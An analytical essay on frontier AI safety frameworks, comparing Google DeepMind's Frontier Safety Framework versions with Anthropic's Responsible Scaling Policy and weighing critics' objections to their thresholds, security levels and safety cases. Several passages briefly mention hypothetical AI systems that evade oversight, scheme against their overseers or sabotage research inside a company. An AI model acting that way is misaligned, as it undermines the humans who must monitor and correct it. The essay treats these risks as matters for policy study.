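Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a field such as biosecurity, then defines the CCL as the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause that harm. For example, amateurs can't carry out attacks with many dangerous pathogens because they don't know which ones could do great harm, or how to obtain and use them. A model could provide this knowledge by suggesting a plan of attack or giving detailed instructions. The CCL for this risk is therefore the ability to give a non-expert significant help with developing a known biological threat.

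A CCL describes what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", including anything that foreseeable fine-tuning or scaffolding would add. The hypothetical model Larch would therefore have reached this CCL with or without its classifier.

Version 1.0 has seven CCLs in four fields. The autonomy CCL is the ability to acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of the model on rented hardware. Biosecurity has the amateur threshold and another for helping someone with a doctorate develop a new and very harmful threat. A model reaches one cybersecurity CCL if it can fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the other if it enables an amateur to carry out a severe attack, for example on critical infrastructure. The last two CCLs concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D). A model reaches the first if it could greatly accelerate AI research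 at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the second if it could automate all AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The danger from ML R&D capabilities is mostly indirect, since someone who misused such a model could build another with all the other dangerous abilities.

Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's compute interval was fourfold and OpenAI's twofold. Google DeepMind's tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase away from the critical capability level (CCL), so the safety buffer was only as large as the gap between tests. If the CCL lay at 6 units of effective compute, a model tested at 0.95 units might not set off the warning, and by the next test, at 5.7 units, it would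 have almost reached the CCL. The 2025 versions of the framework give no testing interval.

### Five security levels and four deployment levels

The security scale in version 1.0 runs from 0 to 4 and mainly concerns who can access the model weights. Google DeepMind gave rough equivalents on RAND's five-level scale for every level above 0.

| Security level | What it demands | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
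| 0: Status quo | Ordinary industry controls, such as multi-factor authentication and basic limits on access | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models, and separation of models in development from those in use | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | No access to the weights by one person acting alone, except in the core research team or where the business needs it | 3 to 4 |
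| 3: High-trust developer environments | Hardened, closely logged workstations for anyone who can still reach the weights alone | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Weights generally out of reach of all staff, even when several act together, and special hardware for running the model | 5 |

The deployment scale has one level fewer.

| Deployment level | What it demands |
|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse |
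| 1: Mitigations targeting the critical capability | The industry's usual safeguards, aimed at the particular danger, with red-teaming from time to time |
| 2: Safety case with red-team validation | Similar safeguards, but no release until tests show that they meet a robustness target; some protection against misuse by staff |
| 3: Prevention of access | High confidence that nobody can get at the capability at all, tightly restricted internal use and high security |

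A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. At deployment level 2, the company would use one to set its robustness target, aiming to keep incidents below a number fixed beforehand. The safeguards were much the same as at level 1, but level 2 added proof before release that they worked. Level 3 was more of an aspiration, because the company described the technical means of achieving it as an open research problem.

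The two safeguard scales were partly linked. Deployment level 2 included security level 2 among its protections against misuse by staff. An employee who can copy the weights can run the model without its filters, just as a thief could. Deployment level 3 also called for "high security", without giving a number. Strong deployment safeguards therefore required fairly strong security, but a company could apply strong security without special deployment safeguards, for instance to a research model it had no plans to release.

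### A mapping still to come

The framework had five security levels and four deployment levels, but Google DeepMind did not state which of them any CCL required. In principle, a CCL could have required almost any of the twenty combinations. If a model triggered the tests, the company would draw up a response plan. It would then pause work or take other steps to ensure that no model reached a CCL without "appropriate" security, and that it deployed no such model without "appropriate" safeguards. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but it does not specify which protections are "appropriate". The company listed mapping CCLs to levels as future work.

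The numbering also made it easy to repeat the mistake that WHO had blamed on its own biosafety manuals. Six of the seven CCLs were called level 1, and so were one security level and one deployment level, but the shared number did not mean that the levels corresponded. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, pointed this out the day after the framework appeared. Stein-Perlman's main objection was that Google DeepMind had not tied its mitigations to evaluation results or any other trigger, and so had promised nothing in advance about safety practices. The post also noted that the framework often uses the word "aim" but never uses "commit".

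Stein-Perlman also said that six of the seven thresholds felt high, but that nobody could call them too high without knowing which mitigations went with them. In any framework, a high threshold is less worrying if the developer already takes strict precautions below it. Setting the threshold low achieves nothing if the developer has no plan for when a model reaches it.

Mowshowitz, in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), agreed that the company had mitigation levels but no mitigation plans, and sketched a mapping from capabilities to mitigations. Models of the time would get security level 2 or 3 and deployment level 1. A model at a level 1 CCL would get security level 4, and the company would not deploy it. If a model could automate AI research, its developers should delete the weights unless they had built it on purpose and understood what they were doing far better than anyone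 then did. Few companies would adopt this mapping, but it took only a few lines, so the main obstacle cannot have been the difficulty of writing one.

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the framework exploratory in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. They expected the company to implement it fully by early 2025 and wrote that it was still calibrating mitigations to CCLs. They considered the risks beyond the reach of existing models, and warned that higher levels of mitigation could slow innovation and make useful capabilities less widely available. Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers, replied under Stein-Perlman's post that the company preferred to try the framework for a while and fix any problems.

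Later that year, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, acknowledged that the framework contained no commitments, explaining that the science was young and best practice would change. They cared about whether the company did the work, and pointed out that it had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities without having committed to do so. This is a reasonable defence of the testing but a weaker one of the missing mapping, because no model had crossed a CCL and so nobody could observe what the company would do if one did. Shah and colleagues did list the mapping among their priorities.

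### The security mapping of 2025

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, replaced the company's own security scale with RAND's and recommended a security level for each misuse CCL. It adopted the principles behind RAND's levels but not the concrete measures, which the company expected to change. Version 3.0 followed on 22 September and was still current when METR updated its comparison of frameworks that December.

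| Critical capability | RAND level in version 2.0 | RAND level in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN attacks | 2 | 2 |
| Much cheaper attacks on poorly defended organisations | 2 | No separate CCL |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation on a large scale | No CCL | 2 |
| Substantial acceleration of AI progress | 3 | 3 |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 | 4 |

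The numbers are easy to misread because the scale changed. "Security level 2" in version 3.0 means RAND's level 2, but in version 1.0 it meant roughly RAND's level 3 or 4. Level 1 on the old scale, the first step up from the status quo, was about RAND's level 3. When DeepMind published the mapping, it therefore recommended less security for the CBRN and cyber CCLs than level 1 on its original scale. Mowshowitz had wanted something close to RAND's level 5.

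It also probably required little beyond what Google was already doing. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, Shah had mentioned that Google already had an insider threat programme and advanced red-teaming, both of which RAND lists at level 3. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were just finishing RAND's level 2 and working towards level 3.

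The security levels depend on more than the scale of the harm. A model that could help cause mass casualties gets level 2, while one that speeds up AI research gets level 3. Google DeepMind reasoned that the people who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons have few resources and are unlikely to be skilled at stealing models. For cyberattacks, it argued that defenders would also benefit from better models, so the net harm from a theft was uncertain, while tighter security would certainly slow innovation. But a stolen model that could do AI research might soon lead to others with every dangerous capability on the list.

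The argument about CBRN has a gap, because whoever steals the weights need not be the attacker. A criminal gang or an angry employee could steal them and post them online for anyone to download. Google DeepMind acknowledged that a leak could be highly damaging, but chose a level that RAND considers too weak against criminal syndicates and insiders. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) raised the level to "2+", with extra measures against both groups.

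Separate scales let Google DeepMind treat the same capability differently for security and deployment. It removed the autonomy critical capability level (CCL) in version 2.0, partly because it had concluded that misuse of an autonomous model called for security at RAND's level 2 but no extra deployment safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy had applied all of its ASL-3 security and deployment measures to such a model. Version 2.0 covered the rest of the autonomy risk with two new, exploratory CCLs for misalignment, which concern a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control.

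The mapping from capability levels to security levels is still a recommendation. Google DeepMind presented the security levels as a minimum for the whole field, and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It may also lower a security level if comparable models are already widely available and have caused no severe harm, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. METR's escape clause had required a developer to announce that its scaling was no longer safe. Google DeepMind's exceptions include no such duty, although the company aims to inform governments if a model that reaches a critical capability level (CCL) poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

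Version 3.0 also changed the thresholds. In version 2.0, a model reached the CBRN threshold if it substantially increased a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. In version 3.0, a model reached it by giving low- or medium-resourced actors help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described the new definitions as sharper. They are closer to what the company ultimately cares about but harder to test, because expected harm depends not only on the model but also on how many people would attempt an attack and how well society could respond.

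### From deployment levels to safety cases

Google DeepMind dropped the numbered deployment levels in February 2025 and required the safety case from deployment level 2 for every misuse CCL. It explained in a footnote that the same procedure would also work for dangers that called for level 3. In the accompanying announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company wrote that all critical capabilities warranted this thorough treatment.

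Google DeepMind first builds safeguards against the particular capability, tests them, and writes a safety case, revising both as it goes. An internal governance body then reviews the safety case, and the company can release the model only if that body finds the safety case adequate for every CCL the model has reached. After release, the company may revise the safeguards and the safety case as it learns more. In version 2.0, the rule covered only "general availability", meaning public releases for production use without significant restrictions. Google DeepMind extended it to all external deployments in version 3.0.

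Version 3.0 gives five factors that a safety case could take into account:

- how much the safeguards reduce the risk
- how likely and how serious misuse would be, and how likely the safeguards are to fail
- how widely the company will release the model
- what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them
- how often people have attempted such misuse before

The framework's example of evidence for the first factor is a model's refusal rate, considered together with its resistance to jailbreaks. This addresses the main weakness of OpenAI's post-mitigation score. A reviewer would be unlikely to approve the version of Larch with fragile refusals after seeing how it did against a good jailbreak. The safety case can also include the benefit of restricting a model to a few trusted users, which OpenAI's tests could not measure.

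Counting other companies' models is more questionable. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, one more release may well add little risk. But this reasoning encourages the race to the bottom that Anthropic had tried to prevent by leaving other companies' language models out of its baseline. Google DeepMind also leaves them out of its misuse thresholds, which it measures against a world without generative AI. A careless release by a rival would therefore not change whether Larch had reached the CCL, but it could reduce the safeguards Larch needed. Google DeepMind may likewise accept a lower security level than recommended if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

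For the ML R&D thresholds, version 3.0 also requires an approved safety case before large-scale use inside the company. A model that speeds up AI research could do much of its damage there, even if no customer uses it. Flynn and colleagues mention the danger that such a model might act without direction while helping to build its successors. Stein-Perlman had complained in 2024 that the framework did not make clear whether "deployment" included internal use, and Shah had answered that by default it did not. Version 3.0 kept that default for the misuse thresholds.

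Google DeepMind does not require a safety case for a model that reaches no critical capability level (CCL), because it deems the model's level of severe risk acceptable. It still applies its ordinary safeguards to such models. But if it sets a CCL too high, or its testers underestimate a model's capabilities, a model that should be reviewed may not be.

### Why a ladder suits security better than deployment

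Google DeepMind explained only briefly why it treated security and deployment safeguards differently, saying that deployment mitigations are more iterative and depend more on the capability in question. The distinction makes good sense, because someone stealing a model for biology and someone stealing it for hacking have to break into the same servers, and the same defences stop both. Thieves can also be ranked by strength. Defences that hold off a leading state's hackers will generally hold off a criminal gang, so each level of security includes the protection of the levels below it.

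This approach to setting security levels probably depends more on ranking attackers than on weights being files in a known place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts it to research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and still uses five cumulative levels, each matched to attackers of a certain capacity.

The users of a deployed model are harder to rank, because the same request can be innocent or malicious. Few people have a good reason to ask for step-by-step help with growing a dangerous pathogen, so a classifier can block nearly all such requests while turning away few legitimate users. A question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix it, so checking who the user is may work better than refusing to answer. Requests to make a training run more efficient are ordinary work at an AI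 company, so monitoring and limits on what the model can do unsupervised are more likely to be useful there. A company can't rank these measures from weakest to strongest without first asking what they are for. Google DeepMind recognised this in version 1.0, which called its deployment measures illustrative because misuse is sometimes hard to tell apart from beneficial use and the risk varies with the setting.

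Shah and colleagues thought Google DeepMind's framework differed from Anthropic's and OpenAI's mainly in having to cover many deployments across a large company, rather than one chatbot and one service for developers. The same safeguards might be excessive in one product and too weak in another.

The technology company G42 has shown that a framework can still have a scale of deployment levels. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), G42 assigns a deployment level and a security level to each capability threshold and requires both to be in place before a model reaches that threshold. If G42 cannot achieve the deployment level, it must restrict the model's deployment, and if it cannot achieve the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. Google DeepMind's version 1.0 lacked this kind of rule. However, G42 labels its level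 3 safeguards "advanced" and its level 4 safeguards "maximum", which ranks them without indicating how much misuse either should prevent.

Google DeepMind's procedure has the opposite weakness, because it specifies what the company must do when a model reaches a CCL but not what result would be good enough. The company must only reduce the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level", and it admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Deployment level 2 in version 1.0 called for a limit on incidents, fixed in advance, but neither version from 2025 mentions one. The change therefore made the process stricter for any CCL that might otherwise have needed only deployment level 1, but removed the only numerical target that the company could have missed.

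The company's safety team thinks the framework has mainly helped Google prepare. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that version 2.0 made it much clearer which mitigations each level of dangerous capability called for. They also say the framework got Google to start work on safeguards well before it needed them. Their example is probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse and are complicated to install because they affect so many parts of Google's systems.

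Outsiders have much less information. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research centre GovAI observes that even the 2026 version relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability, and does not specify who can block a deployment. Outsiders also cannot always tell whether a safety case affected a decision. One Google DeepMind safety case argued that the company's models were not capable of scheming, or covertly working against the people who oversee them. The outside reviewers who examined it for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had intended it only as research.

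## Anthropic's October 2024 revision: capability thresholds and required safeguards

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024. According to its changelog, "ASL" (AI Safety Level) now means a group of technical and operational safeguards, whereas it "previously also referred to models". Anthropic wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". For example, a hypothetical model that passed a weapons threshold would have been classified as an ASL-3 model under version 1.0, but under version 2.0 it would be described as requiring ASL-3 safeguards.

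The new definition also ended version 1.0's single package of protections for each level. Because the AI Safety Level (ASL) number now referred only to safeguards, Anthropic had to specify which safeguards each capability threshold required.

### When to upgrade, and to what

Anthropic uses a Capability Threshold to decide when to strengthen its protections, and the Required Safeguards to decide which standard those protections must meet. Each ASL now consists of a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard, and reaching a threshold can trigger one without the other. Anthropic applied both ASL-2 standards to all its models at the time. Version 2.0 defines two thresholds above that baseline, along with a checkpoint and one capability that Anthropic was still studying.

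| Capability | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | ASL-3 Security Standard | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons | Required | Required | None |
| Automating AI research | Not listed | Required as a minimum; Anthropic expects to need more | Probably a strong case about the risk of misaligned goals |
| Software tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours (checkpoint) | Not listed | Anthropic aims to have met it, or nearly | Tests for the full research threshold |
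| Sophisticated cyberattacks (no threshold yet) | Undecided | Undecided | Continuing study |

The weapons threshold concerns models that could help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use these weapons. Anthropic requires both ASL-3 standards for such a model because it could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to match. The threshold is based on a comparison, described in an appendix, between what would-be attackers with money, up to a year and no specialist knowledge could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic also keeps a confidential list of the weapons capabilities that worry it, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes.

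Fixing the comparison at 2023, much as Vaniver had suggested, stops the baseline from moving as it could in version 1.0. If Larch's knowledge turns up on a public website next year, Larch will still be over the threshold. Anthropic could decide that Larch now needs less protection, but it would have to change the Required Safeguards openly instead of reclassifying the model. The threshold is worded inconsistently, though. The main text refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them, so a model that helped only with production would meet the appendix's wording but perhaps not the main text's.

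A model passes the AI research threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic feared that such a model could bring advances too fast and too unpredictable to manage. The company required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard and expected to need a higher one that would stop states from stealing the weights, especially if progress accelerated dramatically. It also expected to need a "strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend). The policy's table of required safeguards does not list the ASL-3 Deployment Standard for this threshold. This omission is reasonable because that standard is meant to stop customers from misusing a dangerous capability, and much of the danger from an automated researcher would arise inside the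 company.

The software tasks, which were one of the two routes to ASL-3 in version 1.0, are now only a checkpoint. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic reports on its security progress, specifies the safeguards for the research threshold in more detail, and starts testing for that threshold. Anthropic can rule out the research threshold by showing that a model falls short of the checkpoint, which is much easier than finding out whether the model could do a research job.

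Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks because it did not yet know where to put one or what safeguards to require. It thought the same capabilities might help defenders enough to make a higher standard unnecessary. In the meantime, it would consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider restricting who could use the most capable ones. It left persuasion out of its commitments because it considered the risk too poorly understood, although OpenAI was then rating every new model on persuasion.

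### The arithmetic of "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic put a number on dramatic acceleration by estimating how fast AI had been improving, measured in effective compute, and doubling the pace. For the period from 2018 to early 2024 it multiplied three yearly growth rates:

- 4.2 for the computing power used to train frontier models
- 2.8 for more efficient training algorithms
- 3 for improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools, which Anthropic estimated informally

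The product is 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35, so effective compute grew about 35-fold in an average year. Two average years in a row give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000. If the world's most capable model gains that much in one year, or Anthropic projects that it will, that is two average years of progress in one.

Squaring the yearly rate also magnifies any error in it. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, posted the day the policy changed, Stein-Perlman suspected that the factor of 3 for post-training improvements was too high. A factor of 2 would make the yearly rate about 23.5 and the threshold about 550, roughly half of Anthropic's figure. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that effective compute has to be inferred from noisy benchmark scores, and that by the time anyone has observed a 1,000-fold increase in one year, progress will probably be faster still. Anthropic partly addresses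 this last problem by including projected increases.

Stein-Perlman also points out that an AI researcher can improve algorithms quickly but can't build chip factories at the same speed. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, everything else must supply the remaining factor of 1,225 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 290, compared with 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 in an ordinary year. That is about 2.7 years of ordinary progress in methods in one year. So if AI speeds up only the research, the threshold is higher than "twice as fast" suggests.

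The 1,000-fold test is also an odd way to measure what a model can do. The definition refers to a model's ability to "cause" dramatic acceleration, but the test measures the speed of the whole field, so a sudden boom in chip production could meet it without any help from AI. Anthropic has reworded the definition several times. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, an acceleration counts only if automating research could plausibly explain much of it.

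### Two assessments and two reports

Version 2.0 has separate procedures for assessing a model's capabilities and whether its safeguards are adequate. The capability assessment begins by checking whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic tested thoroughly. This means that its effective compute is at least four times greater, or that six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements have accumulated. If neither is true, testing normally ends there.

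Otherwise Anthropic carries out a comprehensive assessment, which should take about a month. The company must show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, even if outsiders improve it with widely available techniques. It works out who might cause harm, how they might do it, and which capabilities they lack. It tests for strong evidence that the model also lacks those capabilities, and checks that any poor results aren't caused by a badly designed test. Its researchers must then try to get dangerous help from the model with the resources a realistic attacker would have. Finally, they forecast informally whether further training or better elicitation will change the results before the next round of testing.

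The testers must assume that someone may jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so they test versions without the safety training that could hide its abilities. Larch's classifier would therefore not affect the result. The result is similar to OpenAI's pre-mitigation score, but Anthropic has no counterpart to the post-mitigation score and instead assesses the safeguards separately, by different criteria.

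The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires safeguards that are robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic must meet seven criteria, including red-teaming that shows realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 drops the old minimum number of red-teaming hours and sets no pass mark, because Anthropic thought the right mark would depend on how well it monitors its service and how quickly it can respond to a jailbreak. This is reasonable, since a jailbreak that works for an hour is less useful to an attacker than one that works for a month. Anthropic must also show that it will find and fix jailbreaks promptly, and decide in advance what evidence would indicate that the system is within the accepted range of risk.

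The deployment standard lets Anthropic give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provide equivalent assurance. A vaccine laboratory could then ask Larch questions that the classifier would block for the general public.

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic must study the likely threats, follow established security frameworks, plan independent audits and account for copies of the model running on partners' systems. Anthropic expected this work to occupy 5–10% of its employees.

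Both standards now state what Anthropic has to show and leave most of the means open. Anthropic moved much of the detail to a web page of explicitly non-binding plans. For deployment, it planned four layers: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and responses in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. A small model might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. For security, the plans include having more than one person authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic can replace any of these measures without amending the policy, as long as the replacements meet the standard.

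A Capability Report presents the evidence that a model is far enough from the thresholds, and a Safeguards Report presents the evidence that the protections meet the standard. Both go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the evidence in each report is sufficient and whether to deploy the model. Before going ahead, they must share the decision and the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. According to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, became Responsible Scaling Officer on the day of the announcement. The policy separates the two questions, but the same two senior managers decide both, and they also have commercial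 reasons to want a release.

### When Anthropic cannot rule a threshold out

If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a capability threshold, it will "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, even without proof that the model is dangerous. It must then upgrade to the Required Safeguards and carry out a follow-up capability assessment to confirm that the model doesn't need an even higher standard.

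Suppose testers find that Larch gives good answers about some stages of growing a pathogen and poor answers about others, and they can't agree on whether a beginner could succeed. Because capabilities and safeguards are rated separately, the company can apply the ASL-3 standards without settling that question. Anthropic expected this to happen, perhaps for a substantial period, with models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

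How strict the rule is depends on what Anthropic accepts as a sufficient showing. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. These reports cover much the same ground as the case about misaligned goals that the threshold would have required, so Anthropic had done much of what the default rule asks for while maintaining that the rule had not applied.

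Version 2.0 also covers what happens when a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that aren't ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance but are quicker to set up. The policy sets no time limit on these measures. If testers found in March that Larch had passed the weapons threshold, and the full safeguards would take until June, the company could send all biology questions to the weaker model Rowan until then. For security, it could move the weights to an isolated network. If interim measures aren't enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model from use or, where the problem is security, delete the weights. Anthropic thought this would rarely be necessary.

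Missing safeguards also restrict training, but only if they are security safeguards. If a model needs the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic will not train another model that is equally or more capable until it has met that standard. During training, it compares the new model's effective compute with the earlier model's and pauses if the new model reaches the same level. A footnote explains that meeting the security standard is enough to continue training, even if the deployment standard is not met, although the main text appears to require all the Required Safeguards before Anthropic trains models above a threshold.

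METR's 2023 proposal had followed the same logic. The rule works well for Larch, which is dangerous only if somebody uses it to make a weapon. The rule offers less protection against a model that can automate AI research, because Anthropic's own staff might use that model to develop its successor before any customer has access to the original model. The most relevant safeguard against that danger is the case about misaligned goals, which is not part of either ASL standard.

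### How complete the separation was

Anthropic's general definition of a Capability Threshold still depends partly on safeguards. It refers to a level of ability that signals a meaningful increase in risk "if the model remains under the existing set of safeguards". If the company gave all its models ASL-3 protection by default, the weapons threshold would no longer meet this definition, even if the models' abilities stayed the same. This matters little in practice, because the specific thresholds, including the weapons threshold, describe only what a model can do and don't mention Anthropic's protections.

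A more important overlap is in the ASL-3 Security Standard, which excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic and the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic leaves these attackers out because further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". Whether the security is adequate therefore depends on another finding about the model's capabilities. A state with its own weapons scientists may learn nothing from a model that coaches beginners, but if the model could also help those scientists, the same security would no longer be adequate.

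The follow-up capability assessment is meant to catch this. In October 2024, however, Anthropic had not defined any thresholds for it, and promised to test models against "forthcoming" ones. Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025, added a weapons threshold, which a model reaches if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic defined substantial help as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Even with this threshold, a state could steal a model that was of no use to its own scientists and pass it to somebody who needed the help.

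The exclusion is harder to defend for AI research, because a state trying to catch up with American AI companies would obviously want a model that could do a researcher's job. Version 2.0 allowed for this by predicting that the research threshold would need more than ASL-3 security. Version 2.1 split the threshold in two, requiring ASL-3 security for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher and stronger security only for one that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic did not explain the choice at the time, but its changelog for version 2.2 states that the main danger it saw in an automated researcher was sabotage inside the company, which does not require stealing the model.

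Version 2.1 also gave the thresholds numbers:

| Threshold | Deployment Standard | Security Standard | Case about misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3: help people with basic technical training | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Not listed |
| CBRN-4: substantially help a state programme | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | Not listed |
| AI R&D-4: replace an entry-level researcher | Not listed | ASL-3 | Required |
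| AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerate AI progress | Not listed | At least ASL-4 | Expected |

The threshold numbers match the standards for weapons but not for AI research. A model at AI R&D-4 needs ASL-3 security, and a model at AI R&D-5 needs at least ASL-4. Assuming that the numbers correspond repeats the mistake that WHO had warned laboratories about. Anthropic doesn't explain why it began the research thresholds at 4. In October 2024, it announced that automated AI research might call for "ASL-4 or higher standards", which would fit the number better than the March 2025 mapping does.

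The mismatch is evidence that Anthropic had separated capability thresholds from safeguard standards. Under version 1.0, a level 4 capability would by definition have needed level 4 protection. In version 2.1, Anthropic could give AI R&D-4 less security than its number suggests and add a requirement that isn't tied to a level. The added requirement is a case about misaligned goals that must identify the most immediate risks and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to an acceptable level, using evidence about the model's abilities, its goals and the company's monitoring.

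In the same version, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. It said that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it would instead review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a good argument against using a single scale for everything, and it applies equally to the numbers Anthropic had just introduced. The changelog also still labels models by level, describing the abandoned promise as one about "ASL-N models".

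Dropping the promise removed the deadline for ASL-4 that critics of the 2023 policy had doubted Anthropic would meet. Anthropic still committed to specifying the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found in November that each of Anthropic's thresholds had corresponding safeguards, but that the ASL-4 safeguards were still undefined and the ASL-3 safeguards had no numerical or measurable criteria.

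### Critics of the looser testing rules

Anthropic loosened its testing rules in the same revision. It now had to argue from the best evidence available at the time that a model was far enough from the thresholds, rather than run tests chosen in advance and act on a fixed score. It also extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, and dropped the sixfold safety buffer and the rule that testers should spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation.

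Anthropic thought that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or trigger far below the level that mattered, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Having to test every three months had also taken time that its teams could have spent improving the tests. A review of Anthropic's first year under the old policy found four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although the old text could be read as requiring an amendment. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, and the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and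 better tracking of whether it followed them.

A member of SaferAI, a French non-profit, criticized the revision for replacing precise definitions with vague ones, which left the public to trust Anthropic to handle things appropriately. The comments, reproduced in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, say the member had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced, and feared that competition would tempt the company to loosen its standards. SaferAI was still critical of the industry in July 2025, when it scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that SaferAI found even Anthropic far from having strong risk management.

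SaferAI's main example was autonomy. In version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tasks, whereas in version 2.0, according to the SaferAI member, "ASL-3 is now defined as" the ability to automate a researcher's work or dramatically accelerate progress. That description of version 2.0 uses ASL-3 as the name of a capability, which Anthropic had just stopped doing, but the complaint is still fair. Anthropic had replaced a threshold that had a pass mark with a much higher one that had none, apart from the 1,000-fold test. Stein-Perlman agreed that the research threshold and the ASL-3 deployment standard were weaker, but did not think that the weapons threshold or the security standard had become much weaker.

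The old threshold was less precise than it looked. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of quietly treating the five sample tasks as an early warning when the policy made them the threshold itself. A commenter pointed out that the policy described the five tasks as placeholders. On this reading, the real threshold was passing half of all tasks of that kind. Stein-Perlman accepted this and withdrew the accusation. The commenter added that five tasks made a poor early warning, because a model over the threshold could easily pass only two of them. A model that could do 55% of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of a random five about 41% of the time. Version 2.0 avoids the confusion by defining the threshold as an ability and treating test results as evidence about it.

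Elicitation was a more serious concern, because the new rules depend on Anthropic to judge its own effort. Anthropic had written that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" in its past tests was low, on the same page where it admitted to leaving out basic techniques. Stein-Perlman did not believe the risk was low. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed them over. That claim was more defensible, but it will become less reassuring as models approach the thresholds. Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic promised preliminary checks only "routinely", so it could check a model after five and a half months and next after seven and a half, missing the six-month mark without breaking any rule.

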